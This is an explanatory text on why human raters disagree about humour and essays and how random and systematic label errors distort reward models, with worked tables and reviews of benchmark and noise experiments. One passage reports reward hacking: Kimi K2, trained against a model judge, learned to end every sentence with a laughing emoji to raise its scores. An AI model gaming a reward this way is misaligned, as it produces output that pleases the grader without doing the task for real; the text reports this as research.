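The view that GPT-4.1 has a poor sense of humour is based mainly on the reactions of the programmer and some readers, so it is partly a matter of taste. Larger comparisons also found that AI judges and people disagree about humour. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) studied oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which people improvise funny answers to a prompt. AI judges' scores for human-written answers correlated only weakly with people's scores. The judges also rated model-written answers as highly as the best human ones, while people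 rated them below the middle group of human answers. In *HumorGen*, the AI judge agreed with the human consensus on 58% of pairs.

*HumorRank* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three people compared 90 pairs of jokes, and one AI judge's agreement with two of them did not differ significantly from those two people's agreement with each other. That may only mean that the judge predicts a person's taste as poorly as another person does. A test this small could also miss a real difference.

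Another reply is to split "funny" into criteria that are easier to check. A developer tried this with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The developer trained it on 48,000 examples of internet humour, then had a second model score each new joke on seven criteria, such as whether it named specific people and whether it committed to one premise and heightened it. The reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Within a few hundred steps, Kimi K2 was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji, because the second model gave higher scores to jokes that had them. The developer added an eighth criterion that gave such jokes zero.

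The developer also tried ranking comments on TikTok videos by their number of likes. Some of the top comments, with 50,000 likes, were just rows of laughing emojis, which taught the model nothing about how jokes work.

Two people can probably agree more easily on whether a joke names a specific person than on whether it is funny. They may still disagree about whether naming people makes jokes funnier, and about how much weight that deserves. In this experiment the developer decided both alone, and also chose comedy routines he or she found funny for the training data. Neither experiment used a human ranker, but one person's taste still shaped the reward, through the criteria and examples in one and the wording of the judge's instructions in the other.

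## Ranking answers for essay quality

Essays on the same question can differ in argument, evidence, structure, style and correctness. Readers can name these qualities and point to the sentences that show them, which they can rarely do for what makes a joke funny. But two readers who agree about every quality can still rank the essays in opposite orders if they weigh the qualities differently.

Suppose the prompt asks whether a city should make its buses free. Two readers, Ana and Tom, agree on the marks out of 5 that each of the four answers deserves for argument, style and correctness. Ana counts argument three times as heavily as each of the other two, while Tom gives that extra weight to style.

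| Essay | Argument | Style | Correctness | Ana's total | Tom's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 16 |

Ana ranks the answers A, D, C, B and Tom ranks them B, C, D, A, so they disagree on all six pairs, though neither has made a mistake. A reward model trained on Tom's rankings would learn how he weighs the different qualities of an essay.

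Few rankers do this arithmetic. Judging by length or polish is quicker, and it gets many rankings of student essays right, because longer essays often contain more evidence and students who punctuate carefully have often thought carefully too. It probably works less well on model-written essays, because a language model can write a weak argument in the same clean prose as a strong one.

### The same paper, marked many times

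In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 high schools and studied the marks from 142 teachers. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) summarises their results and repeats part of the experiment. In the original, the marks for one paper spanned 37 points out of 100 and those for the other spanned 44. The student's own teacher had passed the second paper, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

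Brimi had 73 teachers in one school district mark the same student essay out of 100. Their marks ranged from 50 to 96, but a range depends on the two most extreme markers, so it tends to grow with the number of people marking. The standard deviation of 9.6 gives a better idea of the typical disagreement, since it means two teachers picked at random would differ by about 11 points on average. Ten of the teachers gave the essay an A and six failed it.

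These figures are weak evidence about ranking, though, because some teachers are just stricter than others. Brimi's teachers marked only one essay, so his study can't show whether they differed in strictness or in their view of good writing. In Starch and Elliott's study, the median marks for the two papers were 87.2 and 78.8, which suggests that many teachers would have put them in the same order even if they disagreed about the marks.

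Graders also disagree widely about work other than essays. According to *What We Know About Grading*, Starch and Elliott later found larger disagreements over a mathematics exam, and still larger ones over a history exam. They concluded that the variation came from the examiner and the method of examination rather than the subject.

### Readers who value different things

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 people grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers set no grading standard because they wanted to see how opinions differed without one. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median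 correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31.

If the grades follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.31 means that two readers would choose the same essay from a random pair about 60% of the time, and the same best essay out of four about 37% of the time. The estimates for Jester's jokes were 54% and 29%. Readers therefore seem to agree more about essays than about jokes, but two readers would still usually disagree about which of four essays is best.

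Readers might agree less about four drafts from one language model than they did about Diederich's papers, which varied widely in quality, so the better one was easier to recognise. If the shared part of the readers' judgements had half the standard deviation and the rest of the variation in their grades stayed the same, the correlation between two readers would fall from 0.31 to 0.10, and they would agree on only 53% of pairs.

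The researchers then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found five "schools of thought", which later writers usually label by what each valued most: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. In an earlier study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) examined 20 readers' judgements of 38 essays. They found considerable overall agreement and three weak groupings that could have been chance. Diederich and colleagues had far more readers and papers, so their groups are probably more trustworthy.

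The schools account for only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variability in Diederich's grades came from random error or individual readers' preferences, and the study doesn't separate the two.

Readers in each field in the study agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. We would expect this if all the readers partly shared a standard and the English teachers followed it most closely. If you hire only one person to rank essays for educated adults, an English teacher might therefore be a slightly safer choice than a lawyer, though the evidence is 65 years old.

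### What training and scoring guides change

Testing organisations responded to disagreement among readers by training them, giving them scoring guides and adding together two readers' marks for each essay. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single readers' marks correlate at 0.31, the sums from two separate pairs of readers correlate at 0.47. Reaching 0.82 would take ten readers per essay.

Training alone can leave a lot of disagreement. Brimi's teachers had at least 18 hours of training in a system that divides writing into ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions and presentation. The range of their marks was still wider than either range Starch and Elliott found. Brimi had no untrained group for comparison, so the teachers might have disagreed even more without the training. The essay they marked argued against abortion, and he acknowledges that their own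 views may have affected their marks.

The design of the task may explain much of the result. The training gave the teachers a shared vocabulary, but Brimi asked them to build their own 100-point rubrics from the seven traits, so each teacher chose the weights, as with Ana and Tom. Several penalised the writer for delaying her thesis, though Brimi considers the delay a sound technique for a controversial subject. One thought her use of "you" was the main reason to fail the essay.

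A stricter guide can raise agreement, as the BeaverTails researchers found when they revised their criteria for harmful answers. But the readers may end up agreeing about something less important, because it is easier for two teachers to agree that an essay has five paragraphs than that its argument works. Brimi describes a study by Kahn (2000) of 15 English teachers who shared a rubric and exchanged papers to prevent favouritism. Kahn concluded that the rubric seemed to focus more on whether students could write a fairly rigid five-paragraph essay than on whether they were persuasive.

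Speed can have a similar effect. Critics of holistic scoring, in which a reader gives the whole essay one mark, commonly object that readers hurry and let first impressions decide, as Gardiner (2004) describes in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*. The workload on a large exam makes this plausible. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) describes a test in which about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay and 145 readers marked them all within a week. With two readings of each essay, that comes to about 1,100 readings per person, or just over two minutes for each if a reader worked five eight-hour days. Readers who all judge by the opening paragraph may agree quite well, but they will give too low a mark to an essay that starts badly and then makes an excellent case.

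Judging qualities separately doesn't have to make the result less valid. *Linear Models of Writing Assessments* (1984) compared several models for predicting English professors' judgements of essays, and checked each against the students' school English grades and self-rated writing ability. The most valid models used separate ratings of discourse, syntax and vocabulary. Neither check is a perfect measure of good writing, and the English grades have the same weaknesses as other teachers' marks. But the result suggests that the problem with Kahn's rubric was its choice of qualities, not its use of a list.

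### Comparative judgement

Instead of marking essays, readers can compare them, and a statistical model can turn their choices into a scale. *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* describes a similar exercise from 1912, in which 160 members of an English teachers' conference in Illinois judged a set of short compositions. Their combined judgements ranked the compositions and gave each a merit score. Most of the compositions were by high-school pupils, but the organisers had slipped in passages by Washington Irving, Hawthorne and Thackeray.

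The psychologist Louis Thurstone provided the theory in 1927, in a paper called *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He assumed that an essay makes a slightly different impression each time someone reads it, and that a person comparing two essays picks the one that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount $s$ for every essay. If the essays' true merits are $m_A$ and $m_B$, then

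$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A beats B in 76% of comparisons, for example, A's merit is higher than B's by about $s$. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses the logistic function instead of $\Phi$.

The modern version, comparative judgement, is used in Britain to compare standards between exams and to assess pupils' writing. Many readers each judge many pairs, and software combines the results into a scale. Reports often quote reliabilities above 0.8 for this scale, which draws on many judgements of every essay. Diederich's 0.31 is the correlation between two individual readers, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

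Suppose readers have the same taste and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the essays' merits have a standard deviation of 1. Two readers would then agree on 64% of random pairs. The table shows how the number of judgements would affect the match between an essay's share of wins in one set of judgements and its share in another, against different opponents each time.

| Judgements of each essay | Correlation between the two sets |
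|---|---|
| One ranking of four (three linked pairs) | 0.24 |
| 3 separate comparisons | 0.31 |
| 10 separate comparisons | 0.60 |
| 20 separate comparisons | 0.75 |
| 50 separate comparisons | 0.88 |

The readers are equally good in every row. A ranking of four essays puts each essay in three pairs, but the ranking is worth only about two separate comparisons, because a ranker who misreads an essay may misplace it in all three pairs.

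Fifty comparisons by fifty readers also average out differences in taste. If Tom made all fifty himself, the scale might look just as reliable, but it would measure his own taste. A team with one ranker per prompt therefore can't apply the reliability figures from comparative judgement to its rankings, even though it fits the same kind of model to its data.

A reward model can still learn that Tom values style even if each of his rankings is unreliable, because it averages over thousands of them. It therefore doesn't need a precise score for every training essay.

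### Length and the votes of a crowd

Recent benchmarks test whether reward models can predict which piece of writing people prefer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where members respond to writing prompts and vote for the responses they like. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of human-written stories, and its training set has 43,827. Each pair's label comes from many readers' votes, so it represents a crowd's preference rather than one person's.

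Votes also depend on how many people saw a story, so the researchers left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They also used a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later, so that its lead couldn't come from having been online longer.

Before balancing by length, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a program that only counted words could have predicted that share of the labels. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on the unbalanced pairs reached only 70% accuracy on the balanced test and scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

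The 65% could arise even if readers don't like length itself, because writers with better ideas may also write more. If so, balancing the pairs removes some real differences in quality along with the shortcut. But a reward model trained on unbalanced pairs can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for better ideas, and a policy can lengthen its essays much more easily than it can improve their ideas.

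On the balanced test, the best Bradley–Terry reward model agreed with the crowd's preference 78% of the time. The best general-purpose model used as a judge without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Those are 2025 models, but LitBench is still in use. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models and people's written critiques, tests each LitBench pair in both orders and averages the results, so a model gains nothing by favouring the story that comes first.

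Agreement was much lower when Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on new stories by language models. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed 46 crowdworkers the stories the reward model had ranked best and worst for each prompt. The crowdworkers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to a margin of only 0.33 between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

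Several things changed between the two tests, so the drop has no single explanation. The new stories came from language models and may have been more alike than the Reddit ones. The reward model was also trained on pooled votes but tested this time on individual choices, which are harder to predict even for a model that predicts the crowd's preferences perfectly.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the Reddit pairs and noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. The losers often felt dry or confusing, but their grammar wasn't generally worse. So polish seems to have mattered less to Reddit's readers than it might to a teacher with a marking guide. Fein and colleagues add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

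### What accuracy near chance would mean

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to remove the shortcuts altogether. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of model-written texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese), ranging from poems to argumentative essays. The researchers first removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

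Four reward models that output a single number chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and general-purpose models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that standard reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors rather than recognise good writing.

That may be true, but the average is an incomplete summary. One of the four models reached 62.6% in English, which is far above chance with 1,200 pairs. Another was built for mathematics, so its poor results are weak evidence about reward models trained on general preferences. Its English scores are also identical to a third model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out these two models' scores raises the average to 54.7%.

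Some of the largest differences between genres may also be due to chance. Accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% among the single-number models, and those percentages equal 2 and 9 out of 11. With so few poems, a few choices would account for much of the difference.

The researchers also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The best reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%, so most of the evidence that reasoning helps comes from one model. In LitBench, adding written reasoning to a reward model lowered its accuracy to 72%.

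Still, the 81.8% is evidence that the annotators didn't choose at random, since no model could have predicted random choices that well. The weaker models therefore missed a predictable pattern, though not necessarily one of literary quality. Length may still have helped a model predict some of the labels. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so a model could do better by picking texts of unusual length.

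LitBench suggests a simpler reason for the weak results. Its Bradley–Terry models also give each text a single number, yet they reached 78% after training on tens of thousands of similar comparisons. *Beyond Correctness* used existing models from other projects. They may have scored poorly because they had never learned what readers look for in creative writing, not because a single number can't represent it.

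For a team with one ranker, accuracy near 50% on essays kept out of training could mean that the reward model has failed or that the ranker's choices are close to random. Asking the ranker to repeat some rankings would help distinguish the two. For example, the three-day retest suggested a flip rate between 20% and 32%, so a perfect model of such a ranker's preferences would predict between 68% and 80% of their labels. A reward model with 52% accuracy would then be missing most of what it could learn. If a ranker repeated only half of their choices, the reward model would have almost nothing to learn.

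## How ranking errors change the reward model

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed enough of their choices after three days to suggest a flip rate between 20% and 32%. A reward model can tolerate errors at that rate if they are random and the dataset is large, because random errors mostly shrink the margins between rewards without changing the order of the answers. Systematic errors do lasting damage at much lower rates.

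### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose we have 1,000 pairs of retirement speeches that differ only in their endings, one plain and one sentimental. The ranker has a settled preference for the plain ending in 900 of them. A reward model trained on error-free labels would score the plain ending higher by a margin of log(900/100), or 2.20.

Now let the ranker flip 20% of the labels at random. Of the 900 labels for the plain ending, 720 stay as they were, and 20 of the other 100 switch to it. The dataset then has 740 labels for the plain ending and 260 against, and the fitted margin falls to log(740/260), about 1.05. In general, a flip rate of $e$ turns a true preference probability $p$ into

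$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

When $e$ is below 50%, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the margin keeps its sign. At 50% the labels contain no information, and above 50% the reward model learns the opposite of the ranker's preferences.

Flips also make the margin harder to estimate. Near a tie, a flip rate of $e$ shrinks the distance between the observed share and 50% to $1-2e$ of its true size, while the labels scatter about as much as before. Matching the precision of error-free labels then takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%. The multiple is larger for clear preferences, because error-free labels on those pairs would have been almost unanimous. The table assumes a 20% flip rate, and its last column also assumes that the engineer knows the rate and corrects for it.

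| True margin | True probability | Observed probability | Fitted margin | Labels for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 2.9 times as many |
| 1.0 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 3.3 times |
| 2.2 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 | 5.9 times |
| 4.0 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 26 times |

Large margins shrink the most, and no fitted margin can exceed log(80/20), about 1.39. This is because a label has a larger effect on the margin during training when the model gave that label a lower probability. At a margin of 2.2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, so a correct label raises the margin with a gradient of 0.1, while a flipped label lowers it with a gradient of 0.9. One flipped label therefore cancels nine correct ones. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) point out in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that this ratio grows without limit as the margin grows.

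Because large margins shrink more than small ones, the margins also stop adding up. Suppose speech A's true reward is 2.2 above B's and B's is 2.2 above C's, so A's is 4.4 above C's. After 20% of the labels are flipped, fitting each pair separately gives margins of 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C and 1.34 for A over C. No three rewards can produce those margins, because the first two must add up to the third. With equal numbers of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit has margins of 0.82 between neighbours and 1.64 between A and C. The order is still correct, but every margin is only about 37% of its true size. The fit doesn't exactly match the flipped labels either. It predicts that the better speech wins 69% of neighbouring pairs and that A beats C 84% of the time, but the rates in the labels are 74% and 79%.

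All of this assumes that the ranker is as likely to misrank an easy pair as a hard one. If the errors occur mostly on near ties, at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts, they don't shrink the margins, because the model uses the frequency of those errors to estimate how close two answers are. The margins shrink when a ranker misclicks, or skims so fast that they miss which answer is clearly better.

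With few labels, shrinkage matters less than sampling error. If the ranker truly prefers plain endings in 60% of pairs, a set of 100 error-free labels would favor the other endings about 2% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, that rises to about 11%.

Rajaram and colleagues took people's comparisons of simulated robot movements, with only 100 to 500 pairs per task, and flipped some of the labels at random. On one walking task, the rewards from a Bradley–Terry model had a correlation of 0.50 with the simulator's own reward before any flips. The correlation fell to 0.33 with 10% of labels flipped, 0.11 with 20% and −0.14 with 40%, although the robot trained on the 20% version still walked about as well. On several other tasks the correlation was close to zero even without flips. These are control problems with small datasets, so they are weak evidence about a language project with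 50,000 rankings, but they are a reason for caution when training a personal reward model on rankings collected in an afternoon.

### One slip can flip several pairs

When someone judges pairs separately, misreading one answer spoils one label. In a ranking of four, each answer appears in three pairs, so the same slip can spoil up to three. If the settled order is A, B, C, D:

| Recorded order | Slip | Flipped pairs |
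|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | Neighbours swapped | 1 |
| B, C, A, D | Best answer third | 2 |
| B, C, D, A | Best answer last | 3 |
| D, B, C, A | Best and worst swapped | 5 |
| D, C, B, A | Whole order reversed | 6 |

A complete reversal isn't far-fetched. A ranker who takes "1" to mean worst will produce one every time until somebody notices.

Datasets with the same flip rate can have very different errors. Suppose a ranker orders four answers to each prompt, which gives six pairs. If the ranker puts the best answer last on 40% of prompts and makes no other mistakes, 20% of the pairs are wrong and 60% of the rankings are perfect. If the ranker instead judges each pair separately, with an independent 20% chance of flipping it, only 26% of prompts have no errors.

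Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They divide the number of interviews by a "design effect". For six pairs whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$1 + 5\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ the design effect is 2.5, so the six pairs from a ranking give the same precision as 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent pairs. A dataset of 10,000 rankings has 60,000 pairs but the precision of about 24,000 independent ones.

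The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement. If someone ordered the four answers at random, their flips would have an average correlation of only 0.09, and the six pairs would be worth 4.2 independent pairs. A correlation of 0.3 requires a common cause, such as misunderstanding the prompt or rushing the whole set. If a ranker's only mistake is to reverse the whole order in some rankings, $\rho = 1$ and each ranking is worth a single pair.

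Ranking can still be a good use of the ranker's time. At $\rho = 0.3$, ranking four answers gives as much information as 2.4 separate comparisons, which would require reading 4.8 answers. The advantage disappears at $\rho = 0.4$ if we count only the answers read, and at a higher $\rho$ if we also count the prompts.

Linked errors also affect testing. If a reward model correctly predicts 70% of the pairs from 1,000 held-out rankings, treating all 6,000 pairs as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. A design effect of 2.5 widens it to 1.8 points. Splitting the pairs of one ranking between the training and test sets is a worse mistake. If the ranker misread speech A, some of the resulting flipped pairs would go into training and others into the test, and a model that had memorised the mistake would score higher on the test.

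Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from a prompt together in training, but this doesn't remove the problem. If the ranker puts the best answer last, half of that prompt's pairs still train the reward model to score the worse answer higher.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

More labels average out random flips. They do nothing about errors that favour one kind of answer.

A ranker whose settled preferences don't depend on length might hurry on 20% of pairs and pick the longer answer in those pairs. Half of those hurried choices are right by luck, so the flip rate is only 10%. If those flips were random, the fitted margin for length would be zero. Instead, the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and the reward model gives it a margin of log(60/40), about 0.41. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, and an engineer might attribute the effect to chance. With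 10,000 pairs, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, so the extra labels narrow the interval around a preference the ranker doesn't have.

An average flip rate can also hide a topic on which the ranker is wrong more often than right. A chemist might misrank 5% of pairs in other subjects but 60% in history, where confident writing misleads them. If a tenth of the prompts are about history, the overall flip rate is only 10.5%. But if careful checking would have led the chemist to prefer the accurate history answer in 90% of pairs, their actual rankings would favor it in only 42%, making its reward margin negative.

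Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, put this into a formula for reward models that learn from labels on single answers. For an answer $x$ with error probability $\rho(x)$ (a different quantity from the correlation above), the expected training loss is

$$(1-\rho(x)) \times \text{loss against the true label} + \rho(x) \times \text{loss against a wrong one}$$

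The error rate $\rho$ depends on $x$. Training lowers the whole sum, so where errors are common, the second term dominates and the model fits the errors. Many corrections for noisy labels assume a single error rate. Pan and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for preference data, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

A ranker's taste has the same mathematical effect as a systematic error, although the ranker has made no mistake. Another 10,000 rankings from Ruth, the careful ranker who dislikes sentiment, would only make the reward model reflect her dislike more precisely.

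### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers test the effect of flips by deliberately flipping some of a dataset's labels and training on the result. Wu flipped the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then tested each reward model on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table gives results for the smaller of two networks, which has 86 million parameters. He trained it five times at each share of flipped labels.

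| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, points | Test pairs with a changed verdict | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | not reported | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

Accuracy started at about 67% and hardly changed until a large share of the labels was wrong. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model scored a different answer higher than the original model did on 11.3% of test pairs. About 6.1% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The swaps may not have caused all of these changes, since retraining the same network from a different random start also changes which answer scores higher on some pairs.

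The margins shrank steadily, as the formula predicts. The model's confident correct predictions fell from 39% of the test pairs at the start to almost none when 50% of labels were swapped, but its confident wrong predictions did not increase. Wu estimates that swapping 16.3% of labels halves the average margin for the small network, compared with 32.6% for a larger one with 2 billion parameters. Under the formula, random swaps halve every margin by the time they reach 25% of labels, so the larger network held up better than the theory allows. Both estimates come from fitting a curve to five levels of swapping, and neither network trained for more than one pass, so I wouldn't rely on the exact values.

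Rewards tracked length more closely as more labels were flipped, at least up to 30%. A plausible explanation is that flips weaken the evidence for subtle qualities first, so the network relies more on cruder ones. At 50%, the ordinary correlation dropped back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu compares 0.39 with the original 0.16, but that is an ordinary correlation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the link grew. Labels with half their preferences swapped contain no information about length, so the pattern must have come from the network itself or the way it was trained. A reward model trained on pure noise can therefore still score some kinds of answers systematically higher than others.

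The original labels for all these models already contained errors. Wu takes the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers to imply 10–15% noise in the original data. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, and nothing else caused disagreement, that error rate would be nearly 25%. Swapping 10% of the labels would then raise the error rate from about 25% to 30%, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0% to 10% with clean labels.

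### Do errors on close pairs matter most?

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the small network, the small-margin swaps changed which answer scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin swaps. He concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs, where people are most likely to make mistakes, are far more harmful than errors on clear ones.

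This result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a reward model has only one quality to learn, from three equal groups of pairs with true margins of 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Reversing every label in the closest group reduces the fitted margins by about 14%, while reversing the clearest group makes the model prefer the worse answers. A real network learns many qualities at once, and it may be able to learn some of them only from the close pairs, but that hardly explains why reversing the clearest pairs would do so little harm. Wu doesn't explain how he measured the margins he used to choose which labels to swap, so I would treat this result as unexplained until someone repeats it.

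Even if Wu's result holds up, real rankers don't make errors the way its selective swap did. The swap reversed every close pair, which consistently trains the reward model in the wrong direction. Someone who can't tell two speeches apart gets the label wrong only about half the time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested label errors closer to those people make on near ties. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge to score answers to 1,000 prompts, then formed 300,000 pairs from those answers. In one version of the data, the higher-scoring answer always won. In the other, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the first version.

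They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of these labels and used the models to select answers to new prompts. The large model's score for the selected answers rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, and the same curve fitted the results with and without noise in the labels. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it.

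So a third of the labels can differ from the noiseless ones without breaking the relationship between data and results. The noise may still have made the results worse, because a good fit shows only that the curve has the same shape, not that it reaches the same height. Aouad and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern is clear. The simulated errors were the least harmful kind, since they followed the pattern the loss assumes. The judge errs 38% of the time at a margin of 0.5 but only 5% of the time at a margin of 3. The simulation did not include errors caused by fatigue or a dislike of sentiment.

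### When "50% corrupted" means 21% reversed

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues studied labels with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (much better). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a public collection of pairs of answers, one of which is known to be better. In one experiment, they replaced a share of the labels with random ones, with all seven levels equally likely.

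Replacing labels at random is much milder than flipping the same share of them. If the true label is +2, a random replacement is negative three times in seven, zero once in seven and positive three times in seven. "50% corruption" therefore reverses about 21% of the labels that express a preference and turns another 7% into ties.

| Labels replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | RewardBench score |
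|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 |

The 50% row is closest to the retest's 20% flip rate, and that level of error lowered this model's score by about nine points. In the last row, as many labels are right as reversed, so the model has nothing to learn from and scores close to chance.

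In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the score was 0.846, slightly above the score for untouched data. This isn't very surprising, because moving a label by one level can't reverse a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but never into "slightly worse". They describe this noise as systematic, but they chose the direction of each move at random. An annotator who always leaned towards the first answer might do more harm.

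The scores also vary for reasons other than noise. The score was 0.808 when 75% of the labels were moved by one step, lower than when all of them were moved. Differences of three or four points between single rows of the table may therefore be due to chance, though the fall to 0.757 is larger.

The experiment is only partly reassuring for someone who ranks four answers, because a ranking doesn't record the strength of a preference. A small misjudgement either leaves the order unchanged or reverses a pair. It can't show up as a harmless change from "better" to "slightly better".

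### An early test with disputed pairs

Before these experiments, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) varied label quality by selecting labels instead of corrupting them, in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used the comparisons of Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that more than one person had judged. People voted 22 to 0 on one pair and 11 to 11 on another. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: one on the pairs with the most agreement, one on those with the least, one on a spread of agreement levels, and one on a random sample.

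On 1,267 held-out comparisons, the model trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the worst. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels did best, ahead of the one trained on the pairs with the most agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model benefits from both easy and difficult examples, and that a model trained only on unanimous pairs may learn just the obvious differences.

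The models also learned to judge different qualities. Experts had rated a separate set of news summaries, and the model trained on high-agreement pairs matched their ratings of factual accuracy best, with a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. For coherence, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54 respectively. This may be because people easily agree that a summary is false, while judgements of structure show up only when two summaries are closer in quality.

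The poor result for disputed pairs is unsurprising, because each condition had only 2,000 comparisons and the labels on a pair that split the group 11–11 hold almost no information about what the group prefers. One person might label those pairs with perfect consistency, but a team with only one ranker couldn't tell which pairs were disputed.

### How much noise public datasets contain

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels which a trained classifier confidently contradicts.

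| Dataset | Who judged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

For the Anthropic data, Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu used. So the program apparently judged each answer, marked as chosen or rejected, without comparing it with its partner. The table does not rank the annotators by carelessness, and its numbers are not flip rates.

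Judging each answer without seeing its partner would produce a high estimate of labeling error even if every label were correct. A good answer is labeled "rejected" when its partner is better, and a bad one is labeled "chosen" when its partner is worse. If all the answers came from the same range of quality, a judge who could measure each answer's quality exactly but never saw its partner would still contradict a quarter of the correct labels. A large part of the 39% may therefore have nothing to do with human error.

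The low estimates need as much caution. The labels in the first three datasets come from scores for single answers, which suits the method better. But Cleanlab can only find labels that break a pattern. If annotators always overrate long answers, the classifier learns to do the same and finds nothing wrong. The 6.1% for UltraFeedback mostly reflects how predictable its AI judge was. Wu mentions that a scoring bug in that dataset went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

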